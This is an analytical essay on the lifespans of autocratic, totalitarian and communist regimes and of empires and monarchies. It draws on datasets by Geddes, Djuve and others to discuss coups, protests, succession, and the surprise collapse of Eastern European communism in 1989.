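For ordinary officers, the risk comes mostly from being overthrown, not from negotiating a handover. Ghana's soldiers negotiated a return to civilian rule three times, and the worst that happened to them was that a few senior men were forced to retire. But when Jerry Rawlings led a violent mutiny against a military government in 1979, several officers were executed. Officers in a military regime that looks likely to fall therefore have good reason to negotiate early, and in a junta they can remove a leader who refuses, as Galtieri's colleagues did.

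That check disappears once one officer dominates the rest. According to *Military Rule* (2014), a review article by Geddes and her coauthors, insurgents, crowds or invaders oust military strongmen more often than they oust juntas or civilian dictators. Stalin and Mao each combined a ruling party with personal domination, and both party regimes and personal ones have usually ended by force. On this evidence, a future regime that combined the two would probably have to be overthrown.

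### Fewer coups since 2000

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright extended the regime data to 2017. They found that coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. From 2001 to 2017, coups ended 9% and protests 23%, which tied protests with elections as the most common ending. They conclude that protest is now the main threat to dictators.

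The decline in coups looks real, even though few regimes ended in the later period. The chart of individual regimes shows about thirty endings in those years, so the 9% caused by coups is roughly three. If coups still caused a third of endings, the probability of seeing three or fewer among thirty would be less than 1%.

The evidence that protests end a larger share of regimes than they used to is much weaker. Protests ended about seven regimes in the later period, compared with the five expected from the earlier share. A decline in coups also automatically raises the shares of the other causes. Among regimes that fell by means other than a coup, protests ended about 24% before 2001 and 25% afterwards. The official count may miss some of the effect of protest, though, because several of the elections that ended regimes, including Guinea's in 2010, were held in response to demonstrations.

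Records of individual leaders show a similar fall in coups. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, reported that almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s did so through a coup, compared with fewer than 10% in the decade to 2012. They offer two main reasons:

- Military regimes, in which coups are almost a routine way to change leaders, shrank from 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to less than 10%.
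- Western governments began to suspend aid after coups against elected governments, although the United States partly resumed military aid to Egypt within a year of the 2013 coup there.

Both changes could reverse. Soldiers removed Omar al-Bashir in Sudan in 2019, during mass protests, and Ali Bongo in Gabon in 2023. Both men's regimes were still in power at the end of the extended data. A forecaster who assumed in 2017 that coups had stopped would have been too confident.

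### What replaces a fallen regime

More than half of the autocratic regimes that have broken down since the Second World War were followed by another autocracy. Most of the rest were followed by democracy. In a few cases, the country came under foreign occupation, was divided among warlords or ceased to exist.

Geddes and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of unforced endings led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five forced ones. Combined with the counts in the table, these rates imply that about two-thirds of the transitions to democracy came from the roughly one-third of endings that involved no force. Geddes and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that avoiding force helps, because richer countries with stronger institutions might be more likely both to avoid violence and to become democratic.

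Among forced endings, revolts lead to democracy far more often than coups do. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied leaders who lost power from 1950 to 2012 and found that democracy followed 45% of successful revolts but only 10% of successful coups. Applying those percentages to the 38 uprisings and 77 coups in the regime data would give about 25 democracies. Even if no insurgency or invasion produced any, that is 18% of all forced endings, consistent with the overall figure of under one in five.

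Whether democracy follows also depends on the type of regime that fell. Over the whole period, military regimes were the only ones more likely to give way to democracy than to another autocracy, and personalist regimes were the least likely to, apart from monarchies. Democracy became a more likely outcome after 1990, when it followed about two-thirds of dominant-party breakdowns and half of personalist ones. Of the eight countries where an autocratic monarchy fell after 1945, only Nepal became a democracy.

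The Arab Spring was an early test of these base rates. Before the outcomes were clear, Geddes and colleagues put the starting chance of democracy at 67% for Tunisia and Egypt and 50% for Libya and Yemen, which would mean two or three democracies out of four. They warned that violence during the uprisings made the real chances lower. Tunisia became a democracy, though President Kais Saied suspended its parliament in 2021. Egypt elected a government in 2012, but a coup removed it a year later. Libya and Yemen fell into civil war. Four countries are too few to discredit the base rates, but the warning about violence was justified.

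### When a dictator dies in office

Autocratic regimes usually survive a ruler's natural death in office, at least in the short term, although Caplan saw succession as the weak point of totalitarian rule. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still intact through the following year, compared with 43% after leaders left in other ways, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor described Uzbekistan as typical. When Islam Karimov died in 2016, the constitution required the chairman of the Senate to take over, but someone else did, with very little disruption.

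So about ten regimes fell soon after a leader's natural death. Since 5% to 10% of all regimes fall in any one- or two-year period, several of these might have fallen anyway.

The result covers only natural deaths, so it leaves out ailing dictators who were ousted first and doesn't quite show that a dictator's illness is safe for his regime. Geddes and colleagues mention two such cases. In Tunisia, insiders ousted their senile president in 1987 and kept the regime going. In Zaire, rebels drove out a leader with cancer in 1997, and his regime ended.

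The same researchers examined 61 natural deaths of rulers in 52 regimes, scoring how far each ruler had concentrated power in his own hands in the three years before he died. The more he had done so, the sooner the regime tended to collapse, with the strongest effect in the first year or two. Even so, a researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) said that personalist regimes survive the leader's death about 80% of the time. Geddes found a much lower rate, with only four of 51 personalist regimes lasting long after losing their dictator, but she included dictators who had been overthrown and asked whether the regime survived for more than a short time. Many personalist regimes evidently survive the ruler's death but fall some years later.

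If natural deaths led to only about ten of more than two hundred endings, curing old age would have removed a small part of the risk to past regimes. Caplan's worry is harder to dismiss for policy, because a count of regime endings does not include policy changes like China's after Mao died.

### Regimes and leaders since 2024

Frantz and colleagues listed the regimes in Syria, Bangladesh, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela as still in power at the end of 2017. Those in Syria and Bangladesh fell in 2024.

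Syria's regime had been in power since 1963. Geddes and colleagues described it as "falling as we write" in their 2014 article, but it lasted another decade. In December 2024, insurgents took Damascus and Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia, which clearly ended the regime as well as his rule. The insurgents' commander, Ahmed al-Sharaa, then became president without a popular election. That would make Syria another case of one autocracy replacing another, unless his government counts as provisional and preparing for democracy.

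Bangladesh's regime was much younger, dating from 2014 in the extended list. Student-led protests forced the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, to flee in August 2024. An interim government under Muhammad Yunus, an economist from outside her party, took over to prepare an election. Her party lost power along with her, so this too was the end of a regime, this time through a popular uprising.

Cuba shows how a regime can change leaders without ending. Raúl Castro succeeded his brother Fidel, and Miguel Díaz-Canel became president in 2018 and leader of the Communist Party in 2021. The same party still chose the leaders and set policy.

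Foreign governments removed the leaders of Iran and Venezuela by force. The Islamic Republic survived the killing of Ali Khamenei. In Venezuela, American troops seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026 and flew him to New York. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president, so the regime was still in place at that point.

Foreign powers ended regimes in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 by sending troops to occupy the country. Killing or capturing only the leader leaves in place the officials, officers and party members who can choose a successor.

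## Regimes since 1789 and states before them

The failure rates given so far come from 65 years that included the Cold War, the end of Europe's colonial empires and the fall of most communist governments. If regimes failed unusually often in those decades, 4.9% a year is too high a rate for a calmer century. Checking this requires older records, but Wilson (2019) notes in *Time and Regime Change* that most regime datasets begin after the Second World War.

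Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) went back much further in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*. Their Historical Regimes Data cover more than 1,900 regimes in 197 polities from 1789 to 2016. The authors define a regime much as Geddes does, by the rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, but they include democracies, colonies and vanished states such as Bavaria. They date each regime to the day where the sources allow, which captures very short regimes. *Regime Transitions Revisited* (Djuve, 2021) gives the example of General Alberto Natusch's 16-day rule of Bolivia in 1979.

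A 14-value code records how each regime ended, with one value for regimes still in power. The others include self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes extra power, and several kinds of reform guided by the rulers. The rarest ending is the leader's natural death.

Coding so many obscure cases involves guesswork. When a second person recoded six Latin American countries, chosen mostly because they were hard to code, the two coders agreed on both the date and the type of ending for 39 of 52 regimes, and on the date alone for another five.

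### Waves of breakdown

Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of the world's regimes broke down each year. The rate was about 20% in 1848 and nearly as high in the years just after each world war. If such rates lasted, the median regime would survive for 69 years at 1%, 14 years at 5% and about three years at 20%.

Djuve and colleagues used a statistical model to find when the average frequency of breakdown shifted. The best fit had four shifts, in 1798, 1881, 1913 and 1995. Breakdowns were frequent from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, and much rarer from 1881 to 1913 and after 1995. About fifty of the 65 years in the Geddes data therefore fall in a period of frequent breakdowns. The postwar rate is probably too high for periods when breakdowns are rare, though nobody knows how long the present one will last.

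The low rate of regime breakdown before 1914 may be less relevant to dictatorships than it looks, because the dataset counts colonial administrations as regimes and the great powers were then dividing much of the world into colonies. A colony that Britain or France held securely for thirty years lowers the breakdown rate but doesn't show that an independent autocrat would have been as safe.

Each cause of breakdown has had its own peaks. Coups were common in the 1840s and 1850s, in the 1930s, and above all in the 1960s and 1970s. Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and had nearly returned to those levels by 2016. *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* (2020), by the same researchers, notes that military coups nearly disappeared in the 1860s but returned a decade later, and argues that it would be naive to treat the recent decline in coups as permanent.

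Wars between states ended many regimes around the Napoleonic wars and the end of the Second World War, with smaller peaks in the 1860s and 1870s and after 1918. Over the whole period, defeat in such a war is the fourth most common ending. After 1946, foreign invasion or imposition accounted for only about 4% of autocratic endings. The postwar records alone would make foreign armies seem a minor danger to autocracies, although foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime.

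Popular revolts caused about 5% of breakdowns in the long record, compared with 17% in the Geddes data. Part of the gap arises because the long record includes colonies and democracies, which rarely end in revolution. Part may also come from the coding, because when a revolt leads to a coup, the researchers record whichever they think mattered more as the main cause.

Djuve finds that since the mid-1990s, rulers themselves have consistently led more than half of all regime changes. These changes include cases where elected leaders dismantled a democracy, so the figure doesn't contradict the evidence that protest has become a leading threat to dictators.

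Regimes also fall in clusters, as they do in the postwar data, so their endings are not independent of one another. In a few months of 1848, the regimes of France, Austria, Prussia, Denmark and Hungary fell, and many of their replacements collapsed within a year. A provisional government in the Italian duchy of Modena lasted from March to August.

### What made a breakdown more likely

To see which regimes were most at risk, Djuve and colleagues estimated the odds that a regime would break down in the following year. Their main model covers 16,435 country-years from 1789 to 2014. Its coefficients imply the following:

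- Doubling a country's income per person lowers the odds by about 12%. When the model compares each country only with itself at other times, the estimate is similar but too imprecise to rule out chance.
- A ten-point drop in the annual growth rate raises the odds by about 16%. In the years after 1946 alone, the same drop raises them by about half.
- Regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features are the most fragile. On a democracy scale from 0 to 1, the risk is highest at about 0.3.

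The last result matters for totalitarian regimes, which score close to zero. In the postwar data, the odds of breaking down are about five times as high for a regime at the most dangerous point on the scale as for one that scores zero, but over the full period they are only about twice as high. So the advantage of a completely closed autocracy over a half-open one may be partly specific to the twentieth century. Some regimes may also have middling scores because they had already begun to break down.

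Djuve and colleagues control for a regime's age in their models because earlier research found that regimes are most fragile when young. They don't report the estimates for age, so their results can't show how quickly that fragility declines.

Different threats also depend on different conditions. Doubling income lowers the odds of a successful uprising by more than a third, but it has no clear effect on coups or on defeat in war. None of the three factors has a statistically clear effect between 1798 and 1881, and the effects of all three are clearest between 1913 and 1995. The causes of breakdown, as well as its frequency, may therefore change from one era to another.

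Newer research on the same two centuries looks at who supports a regime. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, report that an otherwise average regime has about a 10% chance of breaking down in a given year if it depends on one social group, and less than 4% if ten or more support it. The pattern also holds among autocracies alone. Having many supporters seems to protect a regime against uprisings but not against military coups.

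### How much the coding matters

For the years and countries that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 487 regimes, 280 autocratic and 207 democratic. The Historical Regimes Data contain 925. Because they divide the same period into nearly twice as many regimes, their average regime lasts a little over half as long.

The difference arises because Djuve and colleagues count smaller rule changes as the end of a regime. If a country with genuine multiparty elections extends the vote from men to all adults, they record a new regime. They also count short transitional governments separately. In Italy, for example, they record one regime from October 1922, when the king asked Mussolini to form a government, to November 1923, when a new electoral law promised the largest party a majority. They date the Fascist regime from that point.

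Iran under the Pahlavis shows the effect on a single country. Geddes and colleagues treat the years from 1925 to 1979 as one monarchy. The Historical Regimes Data divide them into three regimes:

| Regime began | Regime ended | Event that ended it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1925 | November 1941 | British and Soviet invasion | 16 years |
| November 1941 | August 1953 | Coup against Mossadegh, with CIA backing | 12 years |
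| August 1953 | January 1979 | Flight of the Shah | 25 years |

A fourth regime then covers the 75 days between the Shah's flight and the declaration of the Islamic Republic. One ending in 53 years is a rate of 1.9% a year, and three endings is 5.7%. Changing only the threshold therefore reduces the implied median lifespan from 37 years to 12.

The disagreement is again over Mossadegh's government. Djuve and colleagues count the years before the coup as a different system from the personal monarchy that followed, because an elected prime minister had held real authority. This finer coding has the advantage of recording that Iranians had a political opening, even though it did not last.

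Some long regimes count as a single regime even under a low threshold. The same dataset treats the Soviet Union as one regime from December 1922 to December 1991, even though terror was far worse under Stalin than under Gorbachev. But it dates a new regime in Russia from March 2012, when Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in an election the coders judged widely fraudulent.

The choice of dataset affects estimates of how long regimes last much more than estimates of which ones are at greater risk. When Djuve and colleagues ran the same model on both datasets for 1946 to 2013, low income, slow growth and mixed institutions predicted breakdown in each.

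### Empires and premodern states

Empires lasted far longer than modern regimes. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, using dates and sizes compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. The empires lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifespans fitted a constant failure rate, meaning that an empire's chance of collapsing in a given year did not depend on its age.

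*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated this analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years, where an empire is a ruling state with one or more subordinate states. The mean lifespan was 298 years. The median was 210, almost exactly what that mean predicts if empires end at a constant rate. That rate is about 0.34% a year, roughly a fourteenth of the rate for postwar autocracies. At least five of the empires lasted more than a thousand years, while the Third Reich was among the shortest-lived.

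A standard test showed no significant departure from a constant rate. The test was lenient because Ciliberti took the mean of the theoretical curve from the same data, but the fit is close enough that a stricter test would probably give the same result.

Shrinking territory gave little warning of collapse in empires that lasted less than three centuries. Ciliberti, who measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered, found that these empires typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed there until they fell. Only longer-lived empires tended to shrink first, over roughly the last fifth of their lives.

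Other researchers have found that states become more fragile with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis, the statistics of lifespans, to premodern societies. Its main dataset has 324 states from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, and it was checked against 291 polities from Seshat, a database of historical societies. According to an account on the website Resilience, a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries in both datasets and then stayed high. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* also found a pattern of aging in civilizations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE.

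With only 41 empires, Arbesman could easily have missed a moderate rise in risk. The evidence for ageing may also be biased, because states that collapsed within a few years left fewer traces. If historians have missed many of them, the early risk will look too low. Ciliberti's empires had, on average, already reached two-thirds of their maximum size when their records began, which suggests that this data also omits the failures of smaller, younger states. But these missing cases seem less able to explain a rise that continues for two hundred years. A mixture of strong and weak states should also push the combined risk down over time, as it does for postwar regimes, so a rise is harder to dismiss as an accident of the sample.

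Neither result transfers easily to a world government. Ciliberti suggests that older empires are no safer than younger ones because their rivals keep adapting too, but a world government would have no rivals. Taagepera, in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, found that the effective number of separate polities had fallen exponentially over five thousand years, and that the trend pointed to a single polity around the year 4000. That is a very long extrapolation, and it doesn't indicate how long the last polity would survive.

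### Succession in European monarchies

Monarchies provide the best long-run evidence on succession. An autocrat who names no heir gives his supporters little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because they can't tell who will reward them after he dies. If he names an heir, he creates a rival who gains from his death. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that inheritance by the oldest son (primogeniture) eases both problems, because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is young enough to wait.

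Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. Dividing the share deposed by the average reign in years gives an approximate annual rate of deposition.

| Who succeeded | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Annual rate of deposition | Average age gap to successor |
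|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7% | 22.3 years |
| Candidate chosen by the elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 4.0% | 15.3 years |
| Ruler's next brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 6.3% | 9.6 years |

Primogeniture doesn't explain the whole difference, because it spread during centuries in which rulers were becoming safer anyway. The murder rate for European rulers fell from 1.1 murders per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore adjusted for the date, for parliaments and for foreign threats, and also ran models comparing only monarchs of the same state. They concluded that primogeniture substantially reduced the risk. By 1801 every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies.

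The same rule reduced the danger when a monarch died. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) covers 28 states over eight hundred years and focuses on natural deaths, because their timing doesn't usually depend on politics. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but wars of succession became much rarer as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. Most modern autocracies also survive a ruler's natural death, so the danger Caplan saw in succession seems to depend heavily on whether the elite can agree on an heir.

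### Why a long-lived empire is not a long-lived regime

An empire can last for centuries even if its rulers change often. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg studied the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911. Reigns ended at a constant rate of about 7% a year, so half were over within ten years. That rate is higher than the failure rate of postwar autocratic regimes.

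The lifespans of empires also depend on what historians count as one empire. In Ciliberti's data, every Chinese dynasty has its own entry, but Rome has a single entry spanning just over a thousand years. That span must include both the Republic, with its elected consuls, and the emperors who replaced it. Under the Geddes definition, the change from one to the other would have ended a regime. Marten Scheffer's team made a similar point about the societies that survived crises and lasted much longer. According to the University of Exeter, these societies "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

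An unbroken dynasty can contain several regimes. The Historical Regimes Data divide Romanov rule in Russia from 1762 to 1917 into three. The first ended when officers murdered Paul I in 1801, and the second when revolution forced the tsar to accept an elected parliament in 1906.

A few regimes lasted for centuries under much the same rules. The Tokugawa shoguns, hereditary military rulers of Japan, governed from 1615 to 1868, and the Historical Regimes Data count those 253 years as one regime. The dataset includes it only because it was still in power in 1789, so it shows that a regime can last that long but not how often this happens. The shoguns controlled far less of daily life than a totalitarian state would, since local lords ran their own domains.

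## How long totalitarian and communist regimes have lasted

Totalitarian regimes are much newer than the Tokugawa shogunate. The first took power in Russia in 1917, so none could have lasted more than 109 years by 2026. Known cases range from less than four years for the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia to 78 years so far for North Korea.

In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. This is true of the Soviet Union and China only if totalitarian rule there is counted as ending with the deaths of Stalin and Mao.

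### Which regimes count as totalitarian

Five cases appear on almost every list of totalitarian regimes. The table shows how long extreme control lasted in each case and how long the whole regime lasted.

| Case | Most extreme period | Whole regime |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 1975–1979, 4 years | 1975–1979, 4 years |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945, 12 years | 1933–1945, 12 years |
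| Soviet Union | about 1929–1953, 24 years | 1917–1991, 74 years |
| China | 1949–1976, 27 years | since 1949, 77 years |
| North Korea | since 1948, 78 years | since 1948, 78 years |

The Soviet Union is the median of the five cases either way, at 24 years on the narrow count and 74 on the broad one, so the choice of definition triples the median even if everyone agrees about what happened. The narrow count measures how long terror and total control lasted, which matters most to the people living under them, while the broad one measures how long a party that had once ruled that way kept the power to do it again.

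Fascist Italy is often proposed as a sixth totalitarian regime. Mussolini proudly called his state totalitarian, but the king and the Catholic Church kept enough independence that many scholars leave it out. The king dismissed him in 1943, after nearly 21 years in power.

North Korea is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that totalitarian rule dies with its founder. Kim Il Sung died in 1994 and his son Kim Jong Il in 2011. Power stayed in the family both times, without anything like the relaxation that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao. In Caplan's view, a state that shuts out the freer world to keep its future leaders loyal will fall behind its rivals. North Korea chose isolation and fell far behind South Korea, and its rulers have so far survived the cost. (Someone who thinks that the private markets that spread during the famine of the 1990s ended total control would stop the narrow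 count at about fifty years.)

Some political scientists prefer a wider category. Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, use "ideocracy" for a regime, whether communist, fascist or Islamist, whose ideology promises its followers a utopian future. The category includes regimes that have kept the ideology but given up mass terror, so the Soviet Union counts until its end and China still counts. It also includes Iran from 1982 and Afghanistan under the Taliban in the late 1990s. It excludes the Baathist governments of Iraq and Syria, because Kailitz and Stockemer judge that Baathist ideology never claimed authority over every part of life.

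### A survival curve for fifteen communist regimes

Communist governments are the only group of these regimes large enough for a survival curve. *all_gwf_periods* gives dates for fifteen of the best-known ones. Ten have ended: the Soviet Union, Mongolia and eight in Eastern Europe. The other five, if still in power in December 2026, have lasted 78 years in North Korea, 77 in China, 72 in Vietnam, 67 in Cuba and 51 in Laos.

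Statisticians build the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method. At each age at which a regime ended, they take the regimes still under observation, work out what share survived past that age, and multiply that by the share surviving so far. A regime that is still in power counts up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation.

| Age | Regimes under observation | Ended at this age | Share still in power afterwards |
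|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 15 | Czechoslovakia, East Germany | 87% |
| 43 | 13 | Hungary | 80% |
| 44 | 12 | Romania | 73% |
| 45 | 11 | Poland, Yugoslavia | 60% |
| 46 | 9 | Bulgaria | 53% |
| 47 | 8 | Albania | 47% |
| 72 | 5 | Mongolia | 37% |
| 74 | 3 | Soviet Union | 25% |

At 72 years, for example, five regimes were under observation and only Mongolia's ended, so the share surviving falls from 47% to four-fifths of that, or 37%. The median lifespan is 47 years, and about 25% of the regimes survive past 74 years.

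The list leaves out several shorter-lived governments that called themselves Marxist. Adding Cambodia (4 years), Afghanistan (14), Ethiopia (17) and South Yemen (23) lowers the share surviving past 74 years to about 20% and the median to 45 years.

The curve is uncertain at its far end because only three regimes have been observed at age 74. The fall of the Soviet Union alone therefore cuts the remaining share by a third. If Cuba's regime had ended in 2026, the final figure would be 21% instead of 25%. A standard 95% interval around the 25% runs from about 5% to 52%, and even that is too narrow because the calculation treats the endings as independent.

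The survival curve for communist regimes stays at 100% for forty years and then drops by more than half in seven, because the eight Eastern European regimes all began between 1944 and 1949 and ended between 1989 and 1991. The drop is therefore not evidence that communist regimes wear out in their forties. The Soviet regime, which was 72 years old when the wave of collapses began, also fell, but the regimes in Laos, Cuba and China, then 14, 30 and 40 years old, survived. The eight that fell in Eastern Europe depended on one another and on decisions in Moscow, which a survival curve arranged by age doesn't show.

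The average failure rate is misleading for the same reason. Ten of the fifteen regimes ended over about 843 regime-years, a rate of 1.2% a year, compared with 4.9% for all postwar autocracies. But their failure rate was zero until the end of 1988 and about 20% a year for the next five years. Since 1993, the five survivors have lasted another 165 regime-years in total without an ending.

### The same record at the end of 1988

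Suppose an analyst had made the calculation on the last day of 1988. The fifteen regimes had been in power for about 630 regime-years between them, and not one had ended. An estimate of zero would be silly, but statisticians have a usual way of handling such cases. At a constant annual rate h, the chance of seeing no endings in 630 regime-years is

exp(−630h)

This probability falls to 5% when 630h is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on h is 3/630, or about 0.5% a year. At that rate, the median communist regime would last about 145 years, and the analyst would have expected 0.36 endings among the fifteen regimes over the next five years.

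Ten of them ended. If the bound were the true rate and the regimes were independent, the chance of that would be less than one in a trillion.

The forecast would still have been wrong with a broader sample. With Cambodia, Afghanistan, Ethiopia and South Yemen included, there was one ending in about 680 regime-years, when Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge in 1979. This raises the upper bound on the annual rate of endings only to 0.7%.

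It was a mistake to treat the 630 regime-years as independent tests, because in most of them the regime's survival depended on whether the Soviet Union would hold its bloc together. If waves of collapse are the events that matter, there has been one since 1917. One event in 109 years is compatible with a true frequency anywhere between about once in 20 years and once in 4,300 years.

The count also left out some near misses. Soviet troops put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956, and they ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968. Under its rules, the dataset correctly records no regime change in any of these years. But an analyst who asked why the regimes had survived would have seen that several depended on foreign troops, and would have worried about what might happen if those troops stayed in their barracks, as they did in 1989.

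### Why the collapse came as a surprise

Kirkpatrick (1979), *Dictatorships & Double Standards*, argued that traditional autocracies are more likely than revolutionary ones to become democracies. In her account, a traditional autocrat, such as the Shah of Iran, leaves existing wealth, religion and family life mostly alone, and often tolerates a limited opposition from which democracy can grow. A communist government claims authority over the whole life of society, so it leaves nothing comparable to build on. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a political scientist who later became Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, noted that no communist country had ever become a democracy and saw "no grounds for expecting that radical totalitarian regimes will transform themselves". She concluded that the United States should not help to bring down friendly autocrats whose successors might be worse.

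Her specific comparisons held up fairly well. She thought liberalisation and democracy were far more likely in Brazil, Argentina and Chile than in Cuba, in Taiwan than in mainland China, and in South Korea than in North Korea. All five of the countries she favoured were democracies by 2000, and none of the three communist countries is one today. She also thought Zaire had better prospects than Angola, but rebels in Zaire replaced one autocracy with another.

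But she made no such comparison for Eastern Europe, where the general rule failed within ten years. It also failed in the Soviet Union, where the party's own leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began the reforms that ended the party's hold on power, and no foreign army was involved. A defender could still say that the Eastern European regimes didn't transform themselves, because Moscow had imposed most of them and they fell when it stopped protecting them.

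Kirkpatrick's essay did contain evidence that these governments were unpopular. She reported that by the end of 1978 more than six million people had fled countries with Marxist rulers, including about one Cuban for every nine who remained. She did not explain how so much discontent could exist for decades without threatening a government and then suddenly bring it down.

In April 1989, a few months before the first of the communist regimes in Eastern Europe fell, the economist Timur Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. Each person's silence makes the government look more popular, which gives others more reason to stay silent.

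A small example shows why the end can be so abrupt. Suppose a town has a hundred people, who differ in how many others must already be protesting before they will join. The first person will protest alone. The second and third each need two others, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the hundredth, who needs 99. Nobody joins the first person, so the town looks loyal. Now suppose the second person grows slightly braver and needs only one other, a change that would barely show up in even a perfect opinion survey. The second person joins the first, which brings in the third, then the fourth, and eventually all hundred.

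Here the whole population faces the same problem as insiders deciding whether to desert a regime. Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), after its communist regimes collapsed. He argued that by keeping quiet, people there had misled even themselves about the chance of a successful uprising. He predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world.

If he is right, the analyst of 1988 had much weaker evidence than 630 quiet regime-years would suggest. But the theory is of limited use for estimating lifespans, because it gives no failure rate and is hard to test in advance, being consistent with both calm and collapse. It also leaves out how the government responds once crowds appear. China had enormous protests in the spring of 1989, and its regime survived because the army fired on the protesters. Discontent was probably widespread in both Beijing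 and Leipzig that year, and the outcomes differed largely because only the Chinese government was willing to shoot.

### Does the ideology keep these regimes in power?

Kailitz and Stockemer think ideology helps autocracies last, though not mainly because people believe in it. In their theory, an autocracy lasts when its official justification for ruling creates a narrow elite whose members would lose everything if the regime fell. Communist parties required recruits to show their commitment and purged those who didn't. Members' status, careers and children's prospects then depended on the party's survival, so a cynical official had almost as much reason to defend the regime as a true believer. Aristocrats in a monarchy are in a similar position. Officials of an ordinary ruling party, tied to it only by a vague programme, can more easily imagine a future under someone else.

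They tested this on autocracies between 1946 and 2009. The percentages below are annual chances of breakdown for a typical country in the 1990s. The first set adjusts for income, growth, natural resources, ethnic divisions and the decade. The second also adjusts for repression and whether the country had an elected legislature.

| Regime type | Average duration | Annual chance of breakdown | With the extra adjustments |
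|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | 21.6 years | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Communist | 20.3 years | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| One-party, not communist | 8.4 years | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Personalist | 12.5 years | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Electoral autocracy | 11.1 years | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Military | 8.4 years | 26.7% | 4.1% |

The average of 20 years for communist regimes looks low, given that the youngest of the fifteen to fall was 41. This is probably because Kailitz and Stockemer averaged over country-years (697 of them for communist regimes), which gives a regime's average age in the years they observed it. Its full lifespan would be roughly twice as long. The percentages are also high because regimes fell often in the 1990s. The comparison between regime types is more useful than the absolute figures.

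On that comparison, the odds of breaking down were about a third as high for communist regimes as for other one-party regimes. Kailitz and Stockemer conclude that Geddes overstated how much a ruling party helps a regime survive. In their first set of estimates, one-party regimes without a totalitarian ideology broke down less often than juntas but about as often as personal dictatorships.

Part of that gap comes from how regimes are categorized. A regime that holds multiparty elections for its executive counts as an electoral autocracy, which moves Mexico's long-lived ruling party out of the one-party group. A country can also change category while the same people stay in power. Kailitz and Stockemer count Kenya as a one-party autocracy for nine years (1982 to 1991), while Geddes and colleagues count 39 years for the same ruling group (1963 to 2002). For Malawi, the figures are six years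 (1964 to 1970) and 30 years (1964 to 1994). These differences make ordinary ruling parties look fragile. Communist parties rarely changed category this way, because allowing real competition usually ended their rule.

With the extra adjustments in the last column, communist regimes are only slightly less likely to break down than personal dictatorships (2.3% against 2.7%). These estimates use less data, because the measure of repression begins in the 1970s. Repression is also part of what makes a regime totalitarian, so adjusting for it may remove some of the effect under study. Each step up a five-point scale of state terror went with about 36% higher odds of breakdown. This gives no support to the idea that more terror helps regimes last longer, but it doesn't show that terror shortens their rule either, because governments in trouble probably use more violence.

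No fascist ideocracy survived into the period Kailitz and Stockemer studied, and they left out the two Islamist ones, so their result is about communist parties during and just after the Cold War. They also lacked data for East Germany. They point out that mass movements, rather than quarrels within the elite, brought down most of the communist regimes that fell.

### Regimes born in revolution

Levitsky and Way (2022) argue in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* that the Soviet regime survived the German invasion of June 1941 because it had begun in a violent revolution. They open with this episode because defeats on that scale usually destroy governments. The German army overran the western Soviet Union, partly because Stalin had ignored repeated warnings of an invasion. He withdrew to his country house, and when a few colleagues came to ask him to lead, by one account he seemed to expect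 arrest.

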